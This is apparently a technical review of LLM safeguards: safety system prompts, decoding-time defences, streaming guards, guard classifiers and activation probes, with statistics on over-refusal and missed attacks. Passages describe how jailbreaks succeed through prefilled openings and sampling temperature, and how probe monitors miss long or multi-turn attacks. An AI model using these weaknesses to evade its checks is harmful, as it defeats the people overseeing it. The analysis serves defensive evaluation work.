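A system prompt may not make a model better at recognising harm, even if the model follows it. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested two explanations for why safety prompts work. Either the prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or the model can already tell them apart and the prompt makes it more willing to refuse.

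Researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb and a format, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They gave these to eight open models with about 7 billion parameters, with and without each of three safety prompts, and plotted the activations at the last token of the input. Without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups. Adding one moved both groups in a similar direction, towards the region where the models refused, and did not noticeably widen the gap between them. This effect resembles adding a refusal vector to the activations for every prompt.

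The models' answers showed the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the questions that drew a wrong response. With Meta's published safety prompt for Llama 2, the share of harmful questions that one Mistral model complied with fell from 65% to 20%, while the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 0% to 5%. Llama-2-chat already refused every harmful question without the prompt, so adding it could not improve safety, and refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 21%. A prompt that helps a weakly trained model may therefore do more harm than good on a well-trained one.

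Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the same idea on 13 newer models using signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0. Then

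d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Changing the priority from answering to refusing lowered c from 0.553 to 0.302 on average, and c fell in all 13 models. Differences in d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. With d′ held at 2.4, that change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The harmless requests in the test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so false refusals would be far less common in ordinary traffic.

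More precise instructions did not solve the problem. Adding concrete conditions and a default for uncertain cases lowered response bias (c) from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed sensitivity (d′), which rose from 2.36 to 2.41. The choice of model, however, had a large effect on sensitivity. The evidence is weakest for the newest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

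In the OpenAI study, Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt and found that hierarchy training reduced unsafe answers from 6.6% to 0.7% without making the model less helpful. They had changed the model as well as the prompt, so their result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Both findings can be true if training determines how well a model can apply a policy, while the wording of the prompt mostly determines how cautious it is.

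A stricter safety prompt therefore causes the most false refusals in products whose users often ask harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. If a developer tunes a chatbot's system prompt on office workers' questions and a hospital then adopts the chatbot, questions about overdoses will become more common, and false refusals may too.

### Instructions that depend on what users write

A model can also cause harm by following its system prompt. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed the posts to a software update that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, not to the underlying model. The instructions were to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, this led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful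 ones, instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

An instruction to match the user's tone is harmless until people call on the bot in hateful threads, so its safety depends on the mix of threads in which they use it. Hierarchy training offers little protection here, because a model that copies a hateful user's tone is obeying the higher-ranking instruction. To catch the problem before release, xAI would have had to test the restored instructions on hostile threads as well as ordinary ones.

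## Methods that change the choice of words during generation

An instruction in the system prompt takes effect only if it changes which tokens the model is likely to write next. Decoding-time methods change those likelihoods directly. Related controls check the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway.

### From scores to probabilities

At each step the software converts the logits, the model's scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities that add up to 1:

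probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds by exp(2), or about 7.4.

Many decoding-time safety methods adjust the scores just before this conversion, using some version of

new score = base score + weight × (score from a safer source − score from a less safe source).

The base model is often also the less safe source. Suppose it receives a jailbreak and only three tokens could begin its answer. The scores below are invented, and the weight is 1.5.

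| First token | Base score | Safer source | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 78.7% | 1.7% |
| "Sorry" | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10.7% | 93.6% |
| "The" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.7% | 4.7% |

For "Sure", the calculation is 3 + 1.5 × (1 − 3) = 0. A weight of 1 reproduces the safer source's scores, and a larger weight exaggerates the difference between the sources.

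When the safer source and the base model agree, the difference between them is zero and the method changes nothing. This is useful for harmless prompts, which both should answer. But if the safer source does not detect a new kind of harmful prompt, it will agree with the base model, and giving the difference more weight will not produce a refusal.

### Contrasting two models

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, tokens that would begin a refusal are often still among the model's most likely next tokens. To make these tokens more likely to be chosen, they made a safer copy of the model by fine-tuning it on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each step, their method considers only tokens that rank highly in both models and applies the formula above to their probabilities instead of their scores. It did better than six other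 defences in tests on five open models with six kinds of jailbreak.

SafeDecoding acts only on the first few tokens because using it throughout could make answers too cautious and would take more computing time. Xu and colleagues also relied on an earlier finding that an attacker only has to get a model to start by agreeing, because the model then tends to continue.

The method's weakness is that it has little influence after the opening of the answer. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested this by supplying the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

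| Model and defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B, SafeDecoding | 34% | 35% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B, speculative method | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B, none | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B, SafeDecoding | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| Vicuna 7B, speculative method | 11% | 10% | 15% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. *Kelp* (2025) reports the same limitation, noting that the method affects only the first one or two tokens. The supplied openings were attacks, but an answer to an ordinary question can also start harmlessly and become harmful later.

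The speculative method of Wang and colleagues stays active throughout the answer. It pairs the large model with a safer one of 1.1 billion parameters, trained to recover from harmful openings. The small model proposes tokens, and the software measures agreement by how many of them it keeps when it combines the two models' probabilities. While agreement is high, it chooses mostly among tokens that are likely under both models. When agreement falls, it adds the small model's most likely tokens, so it can choose a refusal that has a low probability under the large model. *SafeThinker* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving the safer model full control when the two disagree strongly.

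Disagreement between the models is an imperfect sign of harm, because it can also occur when the small model is less capable. On school mathematics problems, the speculative method lowered the score of Llama 2 13B from 32.3% to 26.5%. Harmless prompts in a language that the small model handles badly could similarly get worse answers.

SafeDecoding also increased over-refusal. On harmless requests that look harmful, Llama 2 7B refused 20% without a defence, 28.4% with SafeDecoding and 20.8% with the speculative method, according to a model acting as judge. Searching for refusal phrases gave a higher rate of 65.6% for SafeDecoding, probably because many answers opened with refusal wording and then helped anyway. This may happen because SafeDecoding changes only the opening of an answer.

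### Unusual openings and sampling settings

Some answers are unlikely to begin with either "Sure" or "Sorry". Structured data may begin with a bracket, a translation begins with a word in the target language, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before its answer. A method that stops after two tokens may therefore finish before the model chooses between helping and refusing. This is a prediction based on how the method works, so developers should test each answer format separately.

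Many products also let developers set the sampling temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the software converts them into probabilities. At temperature 2, the scores in the example become 0, 2 and 0.5, and the chance of "Sure" rises from 1.7% to 10%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of getting it at least once rises from 16% to 65%. Xu and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which changing the decoding settings was enough to jailbreak many open models.

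Testing only one answer per prompt can miss a failure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes a more suitable design, which runs 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds at each, giving 20 answers per prompt from each model. A developer could run the same design with a decoding-time method switched on.

### Contrasting the model with and without its system prompt

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. The software runs the same model twice at each step, once with the system prompt and once without it, and calculates

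new score = score without + γ × (score with − score without),

using the logarithms of the two probabilities as scores. At γ = 1 this is ordinary generation. Larger values exaggerate whatever the system prompt changes.

Exaggerating the system prompt's effect can also promote nonsense. A token with a probability of 0.1% with the system prompt and 0.001% without it has a ratio of 100, even though it is very unlikely in both cases. Mu and colleagues therefore exclude tokens less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. This limits the safety benefit, because guidance can't promote a refusal token that falls below the cut-off.

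The table gives their scores with guidance off and at γ = 1.5. The second model is the same Llama, trained further to follow system prompts.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, off | On | Trained further, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Rules that users try to break | 62.3 | 61.8 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
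| Protecting an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Precise instructions, such as format | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

On the original Llama, guidance clearly helped with distractors and precise instructions. The confidence intervals overlap for the other three tests, so those differences may be due to chance. The extra training raised every score more than guidance did, and using guidance after that training added little.

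Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for following system prompts. If so, it should help most when other material has weakened a rule's influence but not eliminated it, as in the distractor cases. It would do little on prompts where the rule no longer affects the next token.

The best strength also varied by test, from γ = 1.6 for distractors to 2.0 for access codes. A developer has to choose a value before knowing what kinds of prompts users will send, so picking the best result for each test would overstate the benefit.

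Guidance may also amplify a system prompt's unwanted effects. If a safety prompt mainly makes a model more likely to refuse, as Zheng and colleagues found, amplifying its effect would probably increase over-refusal. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes Self-Contrastive Decoding, which also compares the model with and without a safety prompt, but uses the difference to remove "over-attention" from the final probabilities.

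### Scoring possible continuations

The safer source can also be a reward model, which scores text for safety. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the formula for one such method, Immune:

new score = log(probability of the token) + λ × (safety reward for continuing with it).

With λ = 3, if one token's reward is 1 point lower than another's, its odds against that token fall by a factor of about 20. This is useful if the reward is right, but if the reward model scores a harmless medical answer as harmful, the method suppresses it as strongly as a harmful one. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a stricter variant, ShieldHead, which removes high-risk tokens from the list of candidates.

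Scoring many candidates at every step takes a lot of computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes that newer methods such as FaRMA call the reward model less often. Another option is to let the model write normally and rewrite only the text that fails a check. *CARE* (2025) does this by holding back a short stretch of text while a guard model checks it.

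The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested CARE on Qwen3-4B with a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. When the model reasoned before answering, the first judge's figure rose only to 72.0%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it. If every retry fails, CARE lets the answer continue, so a harmful one can still get through. It also never retries if the guard misses the harm.

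### Stopping an answer midway

A streaming guard checks each new token without changing the model's probabilities. The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard-Stream labels the latest token safe, unsafe or controversial based on the prompt and the answer so far. It flags an answer only after labelling two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial, which avoids some false alarms but lets at least one more token through.

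To train it, Zhao and colleagues had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut each answer off after every token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a second model judged the text so far unsafe by itself.

Zhao and colleagues report that their guard that checks incomplete answers is less accurate than their guard that sees the finished text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, is about two points lower on average. In 86% of 813 harmful answers, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators marked as the start of harm. Answers with reasoning were harder, and the guard detected harm within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of them.

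In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to forecast harm. For each partial answer, they sampled 16 continuations and scored how harmful each was. The guard learned to predict a summary of those scores, and the choice of summary determined how early the guard intervened.

| Guard, 8 billion parameters | Stopped by end of marked sentence | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
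|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Forecast, lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Forecast, average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Forecast, highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

When trained on the highest score, the guard stopped more harmful answers in time but also flagged more harmless ones. Computing speed was a smaller obstacle than deciding how much text is enough evidence, since the guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) checks a random 20% of steps, so the next check comes about five tokens later on average.

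These timing results are weak evidence about harm that appears late in an answer, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the test answers. The same caution applies to *SentGuard* (2026), which checks after each sentence and needed only 4.67% of the tokens in harmful WildGuardTest answers before stopping. A guard could stop this early by recognising a harmful prompt and ignoring the answer.

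Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, showed that this can happen. In their first training set, only 2.2% of harmful answers contained any safe text before the harm. They tested the resulting guard on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one was safe throughout and the other became harmful partway. The guard handled 13.9% of pairs correctly, flagged both answers in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. Its first flag on the harmful answers typically came 40 tokens before the harm. Such a guard would tend to miss harmful answers to innocent questions and to interrupt proper refusals of harmful questions.

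Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the original guard on matched pairs in which about half of the harmful answers started safely. In an early version, the retrained copy detected the start of harm in 72.6% of cases and had an average F1 of 76.3 on standard tests. Averaging its weights with those of the original guard raised F1 to 81.0 but cut detection to 47.6%. They released an averaged model, but note that a developer who cares most about catching harm early may prefer one closer to the retrained copy. A guard can therefore score higher on a benchmark where harm nearly always comes first, even if it is worse at detecting harm that starts later.

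### Long answers, other languages and real traffic

A streaming guard has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly triggered on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it would stop 2% of harmless 200-token answers and 39% of harmless 5,000-token ones. Real errors cluster, so the increase would be smaller, but a threshold set on short answers may still be too sensitive for long ones. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold on whole WildChat exchanges, so their flag rate depends partly on how long those exchanges are.

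Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, they check one window at the beginning and another at the end, which together cover about twice that length. If an answer is even longer, the guard could also miss harmful text in the middle.

Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of their guard on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. It missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. Its false-alarm rate was 4.7% in English, 10.0% in Thai and 12.8% in Hindi. Both error rates were higher in Thai and Hindi than in English, so changing the threshold would lower one only by raising the other. Results on new prompts could be worse, because the researchers used the guard's failures on this benchmark to design its extra training data. They also warn that their training only partly covers text that mixes languages.

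There is little evidence from real traffic. The tests of SafeDecoding, the speculative method and guidance all use benchmark prompts. Cunningham and colleagues report how often their streaming classifiers flag production traffic, but a flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful answers got through or how much text users saw before a stop. To measure that, a developer would have to generate answers to a random sample of real conversations with the control on and off. For each slice of traffic, they would then count the harmful answers the control missed, the harmless answers it changed or stopped, and the harmful tokens it let through before stopping an answer.

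## Classifiers and probes that screen prompts and answers

Guard classifiers and activation probes score an exchange, and a threshold on that score determines whether the exchange may go ahead. A change in users' prompts can make the scores less accurate. Even if it doesn't, it can change how many of the alarms are real.

### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The filter gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1, and the results depend on the threshold the developer chooses.

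| Threshold (invented figures) | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.3% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful prompts through. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a filter that better separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful prompt and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the prompt through has an expected cost of pM and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so the system should stop it when

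p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should stop anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

This rule requires scores that behave like probabilities, and on unfamiliar prompts they often don't. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) grouped guards' decisions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were correct. A guard that is 95% confident but right only 65% of the time has a gap of 30 points. Every public guard tested had an average gap of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, such as the log of an AI agent's actions.

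### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful requests are rare in most products, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| Invented figures | Requests | Flagged |
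|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 0.9% of the alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the precision only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

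Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, made this calculation for detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. One of their detectors, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, did very well on ordinary test prompts, just over half of which were attacks. Its F1 score was 0.988. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

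If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89% of the detector's alarms would be real. That share would fall to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, the F1 score would be about 0.13, even though the detector would be just as good at telling attacks from harmless prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that an F1 score from a test set will hold in a product where harmful requests are much rarer.

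### Text from new sources

In 2023, ToxicChat gave an early warning that classifiers could fail on real chats. Lin and colleagues built this dataset from 10,166 prompts that people had sent to public chatbot demonstrations. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe the harmful content in these prompts as subtle, often without overt insults. They tested seven guards, including one of their own. All scored at least 97% F1 on a set of plainly harmful requests, but on ToxicChat the scores ranged from 50.9% for Llama Guard 3 to 79.1% for their own guard. Scores were higher on the plainly harmful requests partly because that set contains no harmless ones, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm on it.

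Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined nine safety datasets and relabelled all 32,460 samples using one set of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled each sample, and people settled their disagreements. The researchers then fine-tuned several guards on samples from seven of the datasets and tested them on other samples from those seven and on the two remaining datasets, ToxicChat and a collection from OpenAI.

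| Fine-tuned guard | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9% | 65.6% |

The smaller share of harmful samples in the new sources explains some of this fall. But Mo and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores together imply that Qwen3Guard-8B caught at least 84% of the harmful samples from familiar sources and at most 37% of those from new ones. The same 15 categories applied throughout, so a change in definitions does not explain this difference.

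The four guards scored within a point of each other on familiar sources but almost 30 points apart on new ones. A developer who compared them only on familiar sources would have had no reason to prefer Llama Guard. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on new sources.

The classifier with the best validation score, measured on samples held back from the training data, can even do worse than a simpler one on a separate test. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry to PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions. Entrants had to label an AI model's written reasoning as safe or unsafe. Condrey's best classifier on validation data, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.834 there but 0.448 on the competition's test. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.793 on validation data and 0.500 on the test. Each score is the average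 of the F1 scores for the two labels, and random guessing would get about 0.5 if the labels were evenly split.

The training examples averaged 40 to 56 steps of reasoning and were all in one language, while the test examples averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, the result does not isolate the effect of either.

Condrey did better by replacing the classifier with two simpler checks, using a large language model to judge whether the user's request was harmful and a list of phrases in 22 languages to detect refusals in the reasoning. This scored 0.640, and adding more language-model judgements raised it to 0.660. Five language models that judged the examples without the two checks scored 0.551 together, so the improvement probably did not come only from using larger models. The winning team scored 0.75, still below XLM-RoBERTa's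 score on validation data.

Training on a wider range of formats may prevent some of these failures. Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in other forms, such as a long conversation and an agent's log. They then used these to retrain a small guard with 0.6 billion parameters. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats or rules, and fell by 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and answers. The training included agent logs, so one of the three tests used a familiar kind of input in a new layout. A guard's performance could still drop sharply if users adopted a kind of input that its training left out.

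### When the rules change

A classifier can also fail because a product defines harm differently from the classifier. The online games platform Roblox has rules against ordinary dangers such as terrorism, but also against things that other products allow, such as directing users to another platform. Nandwana and colleagues, who work for Roblox, built a test of 2,872 exchanges, 892 of which break at least one rule.

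| Guard | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard | 79.6% |

A filter that flagged every exchange would score 47%, higher than the scores of four of these guards. Their low scores therefore come mainly from missed violations, of which Llama Guard 3 caught at most 6%. Unusual rules may not fully explain the misses, because about a third of the violations involve illegal goods, terrorism or hate speech, which general guards also cover, although Roblox may define those categories differently.

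Roblox Guard had an advantage because its training data included examples that language models wrote from Roblox's rules. Without its machine-written examples, the same model scored 20.3%. The advantage did not extend to other companies' rules, and Roblox Guard scored 70.3% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, the lowest of the seven. For a company with unusual rules, training on examples written from those rules may matter more than the choice of guard.

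### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Many published tests give more information about missed attacks than about false alarms. Shire and Kim measured both, and found that one kind of shift could cause misses while another caused false alarms. They trained five copies each of two detectors, DeBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, then tested them on text from specialised fields.

DistilBERT caught over 99% of attacks on average in medicine, law and finance, but only 43.5% in computer code, where it rarely flagged harmless code. In law, it also flagged 25.4% of harmless texts. That figure varied widely between the five copies, so the finding that DistilBERT flags too many harmless legal texts is more reliable than the exact rate. Averaging the results over the four fields would have hidden both failures.

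Changing a prompt's form caused more false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts and changed their form while trying to preserve their intent. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them when they appeared inside JSON, a data format, 79.6% when other text surrounded them, and 91.8% when they had a prefix that resembled a system instruction.

The new layouts account for only part of the 91.8%, because DeBERTa already flagged 38% of the collection these prompts came from, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Nobody knows how common such prompts are in real traffic, but agents often receive tool results as JSON, and software often puts instructions before a user's text, as in many of the WildChat templates.

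Moving the threshold would not help much, because the detector gave extreme scores even when it was wrong. One copy of DeBERTa scored 32% of the difficult harmless prompts above 0.9 and 63% below 0.1. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range, and none kept F1 on the ordinary test at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of difficult harmless prompts from public conversation and instruction datasets. With F1 kept at that level, the lowest false positive rate DeBERTa reached on those prompts was 22.6% on average.

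Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from the public datasets. A developer who tested only on prompts written in-house would have thought that retraining had fixed the false positives. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts from the public datasets to the training data, which might work better.

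### Averages, maxima and long prompts

Activation probes have a further difficulty with long prompts because they score each token and must combine thousands of scores into one. The Google DeepMind study by Kramár and colleagues is the most detailed public account of how this can go wrong. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The simplest design, a mean linear probe, gives a prompt of n tokens the score

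(1/n) Σ w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j and w is a list of learned weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token in a 50-token attack scores +4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. On its own, the attack has an average of +4. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +0.25. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9997, almost the same as for harmless code.

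An attention probe uses a weighted average instead of a plain one and learns which tokens to weight most. This helps, but the weights must still add up to 1. Even if every token in the attack had 1,000 times the weight of a token of code, the attack would have only about 5% of the total weight in the 900,000-token prompt, and the score would be −0.74.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution because harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the highest score. But, as with a streaming guard, each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, so a probe that rarely flags short harmless prompts may flag many long ones.

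Kramár and colleagues' preferred design calculates a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so distant text cannot dilute an attack and a single odd token is less likely to set off an alarm. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced another probe that also relied on maxima.

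The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told to detect attacks in the same prompts. The long prompts combined a short request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
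| Attention probe, using maxima after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The attention probe and the probe with ten-token windows looked almost equally good on short attacks, but the attention probe missed 29 times as many long attacks as the other. The researchers trained both only on short prompts, so a better way of combining the token scores was enough to fix most of the problem without training on long ones.

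The probe that flagged 44% of long harmless prompts shows how a threshold can fail on prompts unlike those used to set it. Kramár and colleagues chose every probe's threshold on validation prompts, none of which were long, so they couldn't have learned from those prompts that this probe needed a higher one. A higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms, though the probe might then have missed some attacks.

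Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for up to a million tokens per prompt did not fit in the processors' memory. This expense is a practical reason to leave long prompts out of the training data, and doing so can be reasonable if the developer still tests on them.

The probes that solved the problem of length were still unreliable on some other kinds of prompt. When attacks built up over several messages, the probe with ten-token windows missed 26.25% of them and Flash missed 13.51%. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.71% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.48% of harmless conversations about it. Flash flagged 14.09% of those questions and 19.67% of those conversations. People who work in security would therefore see many more false alarms than other users with either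 method.

The study's long prompts were also artificial. A coding agent's real history contains commands, error messages and many short exchanges, which could affect the token scores differently from a repository attached to a single request.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the whole prompt. The language model is sometimes more accurate, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

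- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt goes through.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score lies between them, the language model decides.

In their tests, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The margins of error overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

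Google DeepMind's probe can flag a prompt without a second check, unlike the first stage of Anthropic's cascade. This saves computing time, but it also means that no later stage can correct the probe's high-confidence false alarms.

In both designs, the second stage never sees a harmful prompt that the first stage has cleared. The share of harmful prompts that the Google DeepMind cascade misses is

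(share with scores at or below τ₁) + (share between the thresholds) × (share of those that the language model misses).

If a shift in prompts lowers the scores of long attacks so much that the probe clears 60% of them, the cascade misses at least 60%, however good the language model is. A cascade built on the mean linear probe would be especially prone to this failure, because that probe gives a long attack almost the same score as harmless code. The cascade works best when the probe is uncertain about unfamiliar prompts, but the results of Pham and colleagues give little reason to expect text guards to be uncertain about them.

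A larger second stage can miss the same kinds of attacks as the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model than Flash, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Developers therefore need to test both stages on each kind of prompt.

Prompt shift can also make a cascade more expensive. If new users send more borderline prompts and the share that needs the language model rises from 8% to 24%, the cost of the second stage triples, assuming the prompts are of similar length. A developer might then narrow the gap between the thresholds to save money, which would leave more decisions to the probe when prompts had become harder to classify.

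Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini products. But the error rates come from test sets in which experts or language models wrote the attacks, although some of the harmless prompts came from real traffic.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A developer can also make each false alarm less serious. Anthropic's apps send flagged Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, so a user with a harmless question usually still gets help. This lowers F in the earlier rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, and rerouting is a tenth as bad as blocking, the system should intervene when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1% instead of 1%. The lower threshold makes sense only if the weaker model would refuse a harmful request or give much less help with it.

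Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is not a false positive rate, because it counts harmful and harmless sessions together, but it does mean that fewer than 5% of sessions contained a false alarm. If the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions and only one session in 1,000 were harmful, at least 98% of the sessions that triggered them would be harmless.

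The rate per request would be lower than the rate per session. If every session had 50 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard, a session rate of 5% would mean about one request in 1,000. The rate would be far higher for users who asked about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic initially rerouted most requests on those subjects.

Some of those reroutings were correct under the classifier's rules. If a rule covers most of biology, a classifier that flags a student's homework question is applying the rule correctly, and retraining it on the same rule would not help. Anthropic later rewrote its biology rules and retrained the classifier. A developer who reports false positives should therefore say whether they are harmless requests or requests that the rule was not meant to cover.

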